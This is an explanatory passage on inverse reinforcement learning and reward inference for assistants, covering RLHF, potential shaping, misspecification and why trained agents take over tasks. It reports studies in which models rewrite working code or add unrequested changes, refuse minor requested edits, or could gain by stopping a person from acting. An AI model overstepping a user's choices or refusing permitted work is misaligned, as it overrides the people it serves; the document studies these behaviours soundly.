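The noisily rational model and maximum entropy can give different predictions for the same person. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads to a station, and one of them later forks, making three equally good routes. A noisily rational driver who chooses one turn at a time takes the direct road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the first result a defect, since equally good routes should be equally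 likely. The turn-by-turn model might still better describe someone who decides at each junction. On the taxi data the difference was small, with the turn-by-turn model's most likely routes matching 77.3% of the distance.

The noise can also be interpreted in more than one way. Ramachandran and Amir treat a surprising action as a mistake. Economists use nearly the same formula, but assume that the person always makes the best choice and responds to things the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' model is mathematically equivalent to the later version of maximum entropy. The interpretation doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, but it does affect how an assistant should respond, because a programmer who writes an odd line may want it corrected or may have a good reason for it.

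Taxi driving also gives an agent two separate things to infer, the drivers' preferences among roads and their destinations. The preferences are roughly the same on every trip, so a developer can learn them in advance, but the destination changes each time. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the learned preferences to infer where a driver is going from the part of the route already travelled. The calculation is similar to the one for the wall, with destinations in place of designs.

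### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models rarely have enough demonstrations of ideal answers, and people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one. RLHF therefore relies on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives the probability of picking the first as

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

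where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The developer trains it to minimise

−Σ log σ(r(*x*, chosen answer) − r(*x*, rejected answer)),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the network scores the chosen answer one point higher, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher, the pair adds 1.31.

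This is the noisily rational model with two options and β set to 1. The 0.88 above is the same number as for the seventh block because a builder who could place either block was in effect comparing them. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison moves the weights by the features of the chosen answer minus the features the model expected the choice to have. Maximum entropy IRL uses the same rule with whole paths instead of answers. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, whereas a comparison is a choice between two options that someone else selected, both of which may be bad.

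Once the reward model is ready, the developer freezes it and trains the language model, often with PPO, to maximise the average of

r(*x*, *y*) − λ · log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where *y* is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and λ sets its strength. Without it, the language model could move towards unusual answers that the reward model scores highly but that people never compared.

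A reward model usually combines many people's choices into one function. Like the taxi drivers' shared road preferences, this function doesn't identify a particular user's goal, so the language model still has to infer that goal from the conversation.

### IRL in current use

Language-model post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is now a major use of reward inference. Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) as forms of IRL. DPO omits the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so the reward remains implicit in the language model's own probabilities. DPO is easier to keep stable than PPO, but the studies Sun and van der Schaar review found that carefully tuned PPO with a reward model can do better. A developer can also use a separate reward model to score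 several generated answers to a question and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

Route planning is still the prominent example outside language models. Rawat and Rust describe a system, the largest published application they know of, that inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of global route quality by 16–24%. They also review a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that looked at whether readers of serialised fiction continued to the next episode and inferred what they value. The study used the result to compare pricing policies and found that charging for the most gripping episodes while leaving weaker ones free would raise revenue, which shows that an inferred reward can serve someone other than the person it describes.

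The main argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behavior is that a goal can stay the same when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots from demonstrations and then disabled two of the legs. A robot trained by imitation failed completely, but a robot could learn to crawl using a reward that the researchers had inferred separately from the details of the original body. The proof that this method recovers the right reward applies only when the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

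When circumstances stay the same, an agent can learn much of what it needs by copying people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for people who fit the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of a cloned policy's probabilities is a reward that compares any two policies correctly. To recover a reward for use in new conditions, the method needs extra information, such as the true reward of one reference action like doing nothing, and then finds the rest with ordinary regression. An assistant usually faces new conditions because its own actions change what the person can do next.

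## Why can behaviour alone not settle what a person wants?

The noisily rational model rules out the all-zero reward, because a person with nothing to gain from any action would act at random. Many other rewards still explain the same behaviour equally well, and some of them would cause an assistant to make serious mistakes. Economists who estimate preferences from choices face the same problem, as Rawat and Rust point out.

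### Potential shaping

A person at a desk walks through a hall to the kitchen for coffee, though they could have gone to the printer beside the desk. Suppose reaching the kitchen is worth 10 to them, the printer 2 and the hall 0. Suppose also that the task ends at the kitchen or the printer, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The coffee comes one step later than a printout would, so from the desk it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the printout's 2.

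Now give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), with 0 for states where the task ends, and define a new reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

R′ = R + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Researchers call this potential shaping. If Φ is 10 in the hall and 0 everywhere else, walking into the hall earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and walking on into the kitchen earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The whole trip is still worth 9 and the printer is still worth 2, so the person behaves exactly as before, even though under R′ the person values entering the hall and gets nothing from coffee.

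This works for any Φ because the formula adds an amount when the person enters a state and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, when they leave. The value of every path from the desk therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(desk). This leaves the best choice unchanged, along with a noisily rational person's probability of making each choice.

### Which ambiguities matter?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of evidence cannot determine about a person's reward function, even with unlimited data from people who fit the assumed model exactly. An optimal person reveals only which actions are best in the states they visit. A noisily rational person with a known β reveals more, because how often they make each mistake shows how much reward it loses them. Their behaviour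 still cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, or only in how they split an action's reward among its possible outcomes while keeping the same average. It also places no limits on the reward for an outcome that never happens.

Comparisons can reveal even more. If people compare short stretches of behaviour and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the agent can recover the reward of every possible move. People who never made an error would reveal less, because their answers would show how they rank the options but not how much they prefer one to another. Errors provide this extra information only if they follow the model exactly.

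Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent works in the environment that the data came from. There, an agent maximising R′ also goes to the kitchen. But suppose the kitchen door is locked. Under the true reward, a person stuck in the hall gets nothing, so they should choose the printer. The full formula for R′ gives the same choice. Each step spent at the locked door earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and these rewards sum to −9 when discounted back to the desk, which cancels the 9 for entering the hall. However, nobody in the demonstrations tried the door and stayed in the hall, so the data do not constrain the reward for doing so. An agent that assumes this reward is zero will steer the person into the hall and leave them there.

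Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any value. Their proof requires that the reward be allowed to depend on the state an action leads to, as R′ does.

Even knowing a person's reward would not settle what they will do in a new environment, because their choice also depends on what they believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems, but the argument applies to anyone who acts on a model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and has learned how each affects patients. The patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models can fit everything observed so far and still make different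 predictions about what happens next. The treatments now succeed 20% and 80% of the time under one model, and 80% and 40% under the other. An observer who knows the system's exact goal, but not which model it has, still can't say which treatment it will choose.

### Watching people in more than one environment

The locked kitchen also suggests a remedy, which is to observe the person in more than one environment. If a person who knows the kitchen is locked goes to the printer, they did not value the hall for its own sake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites earlier proofs that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity for a noisily rational person, if the environments differ in the right ways.

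Villin and colleagues let the agent choose where to watch from a fixed set of environments, such as different arrangements of objects on a table. The agent starts by requesting demonstrations in each environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests each new demonstration in the environment where it calculates that the person's behaviour would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. After *n* demonstrations, the agent's shortfall in any environment in the set is at most on the order of 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. A larger set lengthens the opening phase but does not worsen this rate. In environments outside the set, there can be a further error that no number of demonstrations removes, because some parts of the reward may not affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

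The tests used a simulated expert and sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. An agent that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in rotation did after 100. The version with an opening phase, the one the proof covers, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the agent that chose from the start. The agent often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. The expert wandered evenly in these mazes, which showed that it valued all ordinary squares equally.

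The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily optimal with a known β. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that standard. The method also needs someone who can set up the environments. A robotics lab can easily rearrange a table, but few programmers would write the same function several times under conditions set by their code editor.

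### Preferences or mistakes?

Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour depends on knowing how people turn their goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an agent can infer without that knowledge. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's skills and biases. The agent has to infer both a planner *p* and a reward R from the person's policy π, and the only test it can apply is whether *p*(R) = π. To simplify the problem as much as possible, they assume the agent already knows π perfectly.

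Any reward can explain the observed policy π if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Without assumptions about planners, the agent therefore learns nothing from behaviour about what the person wants. It also can't choose a safe policy, because for every policy there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

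Preferring simple explanations, the usual way to choose among too many, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy π, because a program that outputs the planner *p* and the reward R needs only a little more code to apply *p* to R and output π. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum. If a builder places design B's blocks, one explanation is that they want nothing and their planner consists only of the instruction to build B. Another is that they want to do whatever they are doing at each moment, with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. Each explanation needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy.

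Behaviour that fits a sensible explanation also fits its opposite. Suppose the builder wants B and is fairly good at getting what they want. Someone who hates B and is equally good at getting what they don't want would place the same blocks. Formally, the second explanation negates both the reward and the planner, and the two minus signs cancel. The negations add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't tell the two builders apart by choosing the simpler explanation.

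Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step but do not prove it. They contend that a sensible explanation, one that fits human judgements about when people are irrational, is much more complex than the policy. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and one person may judge their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. A sensible explanation therefore contains information that the behaviour does not. If this is right, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd explanations over the sensible one. The argument also assumes that complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer takes a single character.

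More environments do not solve this problem, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce a person's behaviour in all of them.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions about planners and rewards will let an agent infer the rest from data. Some can be very modest. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the builder who hates B, and making the reward depend only on the finished wall excludes the one who wants to do whatever they are doing.

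Finding the exact form and size of people's biases is harder. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches: writing known biases into the human model by hand and learning the model from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

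### How far do errors in the human model spread?

Any model of a person that a developer can write down will be somewhat wrong, an error known as misspecification. In the ten-block example, suppose the agent assumes a β of 2 when the true value is 0.5. After one B block, it assigns B a probability of 83% when the correct figure is 52%, so it will be wrong in almost half the sessions in which it is that confident. This particular error would fade if the builder had many such choices to make, because even at β = 0.5 they pick the right block 62% of the time.

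Observing more choices does not correct a systematic error in how the agent interprets them. For example, if the person at the desk would get a reward of 3 from coffee and 2 from the printer, but has a discount factor of 0.5, coffee is worth only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from the desk, so they go to the printer. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the reward from coffee is less than 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2, when it is actually 3, and becomes more confident in this inference each time the person repeats the choice.

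Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as joystick movements. For any set of recorded demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the agent's model in every state, but whose reward the agent infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact joystick positions in the recordings. This barely alters their overall behaviour, but it misleads the agent because the agent has only the recordings to learn from. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to have biases at precisely those positions.

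The encouraging result is that, under a further condition, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2 / *c*) × D.

Here D is the average divergence between the human model and the person's real behaviour in the states they visit, and *c* measures how strongly the probabilities of actions depend on the reward. Halving D halves the bound. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising one option's reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. For example, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition. But in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward,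 either with simulated biases or with data from real people.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubt this optimism because the proof assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of parameters. Doubling every reward changes that distance without changing what anyone should do, while two very small rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure removes the effects of shaping and scale, so it is zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy the same way. They use it to derive the precise conditions under which a human model is robust to a given misspecification, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

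The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues describe a favourable case in which better models of human behaviour reliably improve the inferred reward, and Skalse and Abate show that developers cannot assume this case holds. Hong and colleagues also concede that some new environments amplify even a small error in the reward. For an assistant that changes its user's environment, Skalse and Abate's more pessimistic result is probably the better guide.

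An agent can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about a person's available options were catastrophic in some cases. For example, if a robot arm's joystick is in the wrong mode, the user can't tilt the wrist, and an agent that doesn't account for modes could conclude that the user wants the wrist level.

### People who are still learning

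*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who, unlike those in the earlier cases, is still finding out what they want. The person faces four options, each of which gives one point with its own fixed but unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, the person requests an option, a robot either grants the request or chooses another option, and the person sees whether the chosen option gives a point. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards.

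In one test, a simulated person asked for the option with the best record so far 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise. Compared with no help, a robot trained to help this kind of learner raised the person's score by 2.13 points on average. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best option and only made occasional slips lowered it by 3.95 points. Chan and colleagues tried five kinds of learner, and for four of them, a robot that ignored the learning was worse than no help.

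Suppose someone who always has lunch at the same café tries a new one on a bad day and goes back to the old one. A robot that always picks their most frequent choice treats this as a preference and keeps sending them to the old café, so neither of them discovers that the new one is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot can get stuck like this forever. A robot that expects the person to be learning what they like can avoid this by trying every option now and then, less and less often, and otherwise choosing what the person asks for most. In a version where the robot could either act or let the person act, the trained robot first explored for the person, then watched what they chose, and finally settled on their apparent favourite.

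A robot that assumes the wrong type of learner could also do harm, though usually less than one that ignores the learning altogether. One robot trained to help a learner who picks the option with the best record so far also helped three other types. A learner who kept an option after a payoff and switched after a failure did poorly alone but very well with a robot, because the learner's requests revealed every result. These learners were all computer programs following simple rules, so the experiments can't show how much harm the same mistake would do to real people.

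Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, extend the question to tasks with many states. If an observer knows only that the person's average loss, compared with making the best choices throughout, shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by treating the person's latest action in each state as the best one. But no method can guarantee recovering how good the other actions are. An assistant needs that information when the person's favourite option becomes unavailable and it has to offer the next best one.

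The observer can recover more if the person gradually settles into noisily rational behaviour with a known β, because the person keeps choosing inferior options at rates that depend on how good those options are. The observer can then estimate the whole reward from how often the person chooses each action, after fixing an overall level for the rewards.

People also vary in how far ahead they look. Standard methods model a person as weighing up all future steps, but real planning is shallow and becomes shallower under time pressure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a set of policies that share one reward but look different numbers of steps ahead, from two to ten in a road-crossing game. They then trained another network to mix these policies in each situation. On episodes held out from training,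 this raised the share of players' actions predicted correctly from 54.9% to 64.7% in the road-crossing game (52 players) and from 62.9% to 71.8% in a driving game (47 players).

Better prediction doesn't show that the inferred reward is any closer to what the players wanted. The shared reward was consistent with the one the standard method found, so the gain seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan. Either the standard assumption barely distorted the inferred reward on these tasks, or both methods made the same error.

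### Keeping every reward that fits

A developer can also avoid modelling people's mistakes in detail and assume only a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several imperfect demonstrators. The developer states a limit for each one, and the agent keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits.

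Suppose a builder placed three B blocks and one A block in the last four steps, and the developer declares that the builder lost at most one point by these choices. A reward of 1 for each B block and 0 for each A block fits, because the builder lost only the one point for the A block. A reward of 1 for each A block and 0 for each B block does not fit, because the builder would have lost three points.

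Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of surviving rewards, and the paper proves that the set shrinks if the demonstrator covers enough new ground and their declared limit is small enough. It also proves that the set can come close to the rewards that would make an optimal demonstrator's behaviour best, even if no real demonstrator was nearly optimal. This requires every badly wrong reward to conflict with at least one declared limit, so the demonstrators must be varied and their declared limits must be close to the truth.

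A declaration that is too strict can exclude the true reward, as it does if the builder in the example wanted A and made three mistakes. An uninformative reward that values both kinds of block equally is consistent with any declaration, so the developer needs an additional rule to exclude it.

The agent has to act on one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and these may lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) compare ways to choose in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Many methods pick any reward that fits, which works only by luck. An agent can instead minimise its worst loss over the whole set, but this is hard to compute and tends to make the agent too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the rewards. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some behaviours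 before the agent has seen any data, so they correct the weights to remove this bias. They then derive a formula for the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

The method still requires knowing which of the standard human models the person fits. It also uses only the demonstrations, so it will give the same help to two people who behave alike but want different things in the new environment.

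## Why would an agent trained in these ways take over the task?

Ellis and colleagues claim that imitating experts and optimising an inferred reward both "often encourage agents to complete tasks on their own", but their experiments don't isolate this effect. They compare their own assistant with untrained language models and with models fine-tuned to continue a program for 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random number up to 30. None of the assistants compared learned from an inferred reward, and the fine-tuned ones were designed to make short suggestions. The claim is therefore based mostly on reasoning about what agents learn from each method.

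An agent trained in these ways might take over the task for at least four reasons. Demonstrations may show one person doing the whole job. The agent may have to guess where the demonstrator knew what to choose. The reward may depend on results but not on who produced them. And people may judge each response by itself, which favours a full answer over a question. These possible causes call for different remedies, and some could just as easily make the agent passive.

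### Recordings of people working alone

In the ten-block wall, every recorded step shows a past builder placing a block. The builders never wait, because they have no one to wait for. A cloned policy therefore gives waiting a probability near zero, and if it can act at every step, it builds the whole wall. Code repositories have the same gap, because nothing in a complete file marks where a helper should have stopped. A developer can impose a stop after 10 or 20 tokens, as Ellis and colleagues did for their comparison, but a fixed length stops the helper at an arbitrary place rather than at a decision point.

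This explanation is incomplete, because training on solo work can also produce an agent that does almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model to imitate real Minecraft players building houses, used it to generate 10,000 recordings of houses under construction, deleted the house plan from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. As an assistant, this network acted only when it predicted the next action with high probability, and it built 2.3% of the house. This is probably because Minecraft players, unlike the builders of the wall, also use actions to move around. When many different blocks could come next, placing any particular one is less probable than taking a step, so the agent takes a step.

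Training on recordings of people who are helping, and who don't know the goal, removes two problems at once. Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on nine sessions in which an experienced player who could not see the plan helped someone build. The assistant's share of the house rose only to 2.9%, but this is a weak test because there were so few sessions.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) had more data on a narrower kind of restraint. They studied over-editing, where a model fixes a bug but also rewrites code that worked. In one example, a function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The researchers damaged working functions in specified ways, so that the smallest repair was to undo the damage, and fine-tuned a small language model on 4,141 of these repairs. These demonstrations taught the model restraint, but it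 lost a good deal of its competence. On the kinds of bug it had trained on, it repaired 93.2% of the functions and changed almost nothing else. On 20 new kinds, its successful repairs were still small, but it repaired only 45.8% of the functions. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

### Guessing at a fork

Ellis and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that an assistant's suggestion can look just like what an expert would write and still solve a different problem from the one the user has in mind. The expert in the demonstration knew the goal, but the agent has to continue without knowing it, so the most likely continuation may belong to a program the user isn't trying to write.

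The wall shows what this costs. Suppose the agent places all ten blocks without pausing and chooses design A, which the person wants with probability 0.6. If the person does want A, the agent saves them 10 actions. If they want B, the six shared blocks save 6 actions and the four wrong ones add 4, which leaves a saving of 2. On average the agent saves

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 actions.

The agent could also place the six shared blocks, let the person place the seventh, and then finish whichever design that block belongs to. If the person makes no mistakes, this saves 9 actions every time. When the likelier design has probability *p*, carrying on saves 2 + 8*p* actions, which is more than stopping saves only if *p* is above 0.875.

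A cloned agent may save fewer than 6.8 actions. If it samples its actions from the probabilities it learned, it picks A 60% of the time whatever the person wants. Its choice then matches theirs with probability 0.52, and it saves about 6.2 actions. It also treats its own guess as evidence. In the recordings, everyone who placed A's seventh block wanted A, so once the agent has placed that block itself, it gives A's eighth block a probability near 1, although the person has revealed nothing. If the person removes the block, the wall is back to six blocks, and a policy whose only input is the wall may place the same block again.

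An agent that keeps a probability for each design and updates it only on the person's actions avoids these errors, but many systems that infer a reward don't work this way. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) point out in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* that the usual approach learns the reward first and then automates the task in a separate phase. The agent has therefore stopped learning by the time it reaches a fork.

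Guessing can still be worthwhile if the agent places only A's seventh block and then watches. If the person leaves the block alone, the agent finishes A and saves 10 actions. If the person replaces it with B's block, they spend one action on the correction, but the agent can still finish B, so it saves 6 − 1 + 3 = 8. The average is 9.2, slightly better than stopping. But the person also has to check the guess. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues count reading a token as a fifth of the effort of writing one. If checking a block likewise takes a fifth of an action, guessing saves exactly as much as stopping. So if labour is all that matters, most of the loss in the 6.8 figure comes from placing four blocks before looking at the person's reaction. Someone who wanted to choose the design themselves would still prefer the agent to stop.

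### Rewards that ignore who did the work

Even when the agent knows the design and doesn't have to guess, it can take over the task if its reward depends only on results. The Minecraft reward works this way, since a correct block earns +1 whichever player places it.

For example, a finished wall is worth 10, each step of delay multiplies this value by 0.99, and only one of the two can work at a time. The person needs three steps to place a block and the agent needs one. The wall is initially worth 9.0 if the agent builds everything, 8.2 if they place five blocks each, and 7.4 if the person builds alone, so the best policy is for the agent to build everything. Without the delay factor, all three plans would be worth 10 and therefore equally good. The agent could do nothing without losing any reward, as long as the person was going to finish the wall.

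This depends on the particular reward. The reward in an assistance game can depend separately on the person's action and the agent's action. If the person also gained more than 0.2 for placing each of the last four blocks themselves, the best plan would be for the agent to place the first six and leave the rest to the person.

Rewarding the agent only for its own contributions strengthens its incentive to take over the task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this after their first assistants learned to place hardly any blocks, and it raised the share of the house that one version built from 2.2% to 3.5%. In a footnote, they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself. The agent can't earn the reward for a correct block if the person places it first. The warning is about the incentive, and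 the assistant they trained this way was still barely helpful. Cursor also rewards its model only for its own accepted suggestions, but those suggestions can't prevent the user from typing.

An agent can't infer from recordings of solo work how much a person cares about doing the work themselves. The person placed every block in those recordings, so any value for placing a block personally fits the data equally well. The agent needs evidence from situations where the person could have let something else do the job. The wheelchair users who preferred a joystick to a faster automatic grasp gave this kind of evidence.

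Shared work produces such evidence all the time, but it is hard to interpret. A programmer who rejects a suggestion may think the code is wrong, may want to write it themselves, or may not have read it. In the wall task, the clearest sign would be a person replacing a correct block with an identical one. This takes two actions and leaves the wall the same, so a noisily rational person is unlikely to do it unless they care who placed the block. But an agent whose human model allows only for preferences about the finished wall would treat the replacement as a mistake. In principle, a developer could therefore infer such a reward if they had records of people working with a helper and a human model in which people can value doing things themselves.

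### Feedback on one response at a time

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages an assistant from asking questions or hedging because it relies on ratings of single answers, which train the assistant to seek a high rating immediately.

In the same wall example, which response scores higher can depend on when they are scored. Suppose one response is a complete wall in design A, and the other is the six shared blocks followed by the question "A or B?" Someone who scores them immediately, by the labour saved so far, gives the complete wall 6.8 on average and the second response 6. If answering the question takes one action and the agent then finishes the wall, the second response ends up saving 9. Immediate scoring favours the complete wall whenever *p* is above 0.5, but scoring at the end favours it only when *p* is above 0.875.

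*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this reversal. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote a complete function that also converted the text to lower case and dropped punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another response asked which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the complete function, although it was wrong. A score based only on task success gave both responses zero, because the second contained no solution yet. When the researchers simulated two or three further turns and scored the result, the response that asked questions scored much higher. They describe the ordinary model as passive, because it doesn't take the initiative in the conversation. By the definitions used here, its unrequested additions are a small takeover, since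 the model made choices that belonged to the user.

Their training method, CollabLLM, builds this longer view into the reward. For each candidate response, a simulated user with a definite goal continues the conversation with the model for a set number of turns. The program scores the whole conversation by adding the quality of the final result, a penalty for length, and another language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. The candidate's reward is its average score over possible continuations. The developers then train the model with PPO or DPO to prefer responses with higher rewards, which requires no new human labels.

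In tests with simulated users, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with online DPO passed 13.0% of coding tests and solved 16.5% of maths problems. The original model scored 9.3% and 11.0%, or 11.0% and 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. The trained model also scored far higher for interactivity, but this is weaker evidence because its training reward included an interactivity rating.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward's time span in models trained for document editing. Models rewarded only for the immediate response did worse than models whose reward also covered the next one, two or three turns. The rewards had the same ingredients and differed only in time span, so this comparison is the most direct support for any of the four explanations.

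Looking ahead also led to unnecessary questions. On questions not used in training, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also asked in 28% of the clear cases, up from 10%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model and the work took 10.4% less time, so the questions seem to have been worth asking on that task. Some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

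### When the same methods make an agent do too little

A guess that is right with probability *p* is worth 2*p* − 1 actions on average. With two possible designs, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so guessing its block never loses actions on average. With ten equally likely designs, each with a different seventh block, a guess would be worth −0.8 actions, and an agent that maximised this reward would wait. The Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible houses, which helps to explain why assistants built so little whether they were trained by trial and error or by imitation. When one continuation is much more likely than the rest, as in familiar-looking code, the same training pushes the agent to carry on.

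This also depends on whether the agent is allowed to wait, and on who can catch its mistakes. De Peuter and Kaski note that an agent unsure of the reward must be more cautious when it acts in the person's place than when it gives advice, because the person can reject bad advice. An agent that accounts for this uncertainty may therefore do very little if it can only act, but offer suggestions readily if it can advise.

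A reward designed to prevent takeover can make an agent do too little. *CROCODIL* (2026) describes a code-editing model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping the new code similar to the old. The model stayed within the requested scope where the original model had added unrelated definitions, one of which stopped the program from compiling. But it was also more likely to refuse a requested edit that seemed too minor, such as applying a name change to the rest of a function.

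Agents can also push work back onto the person. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can check their answers with a simulated user before the task ends. A reward for task success encourages such agents to consult the user heavily, because each consultation can improve the answer and doesn't reduce the reward. Subtracting a penalty for every consultation reduced the burden on the user but could also harm task performance. Their method first fine-tunes the agent on examples of planning and of revising wrong assumptions. It then penalises the agent for consulting the user twice in a row without gathering information elsewhere in between, rather than for every consultation.

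### Are benchmarks to blame?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Position*. They argue that research on coding agents has settled on a single objective, completing tasks alone. Researchers write harder benchmarks, build systems to pass them, and collect training data from the successful runs. A typical benchmark records only whether the final code works, not how well the agent understood the user or let them steer. On this account, agents take over because of what the field measures, and they would do so with or without imitation or an inferred reward.

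If so, an agent trained only on task success should become a worse collaborator. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this with a model that had to find which functions in a program needed changing. The requests were deliberately vague, but the model could question a simulated user. Each user had preferences about the interaction, such as getting all the questions at the start. The researchers trained the same model with the same algorithm but varied the reward. The effort score in the table is the percentage of sessions that demanded little of the user. A session does not count if the agent asks hard questions, or if it answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything.

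| | Task score | Low user effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Reward for task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Added rewards for easy questions and followed preferences | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The task-only reward made the agent more successful but less considerate, and the added rewards reversed the loss of consideration while barely reducing its success. The harm is clearer for preferences than for effort. The effort score barely fell on this task, and it rose slightly on a web research task, from 37.6 to 39.6. The preferences also concern how the agent communicates, not which parts of the work the user wants to keep, so this is indirect evidence about takeover.

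Zhu and colleagues varied the reward for code repair in the same way. They measured excess editing as the fraction of a function's tokens that the model changed, minus the fraction that the smallest repair would change. A model trained by reinforcement learning to produce working repairs had an average excess of 0.189. When they also subtracted the excess from the reward, the average fell to 0.050, and the share of bugs repaired rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. Unlike the fine-tuned model, this one kept its general coding ability.

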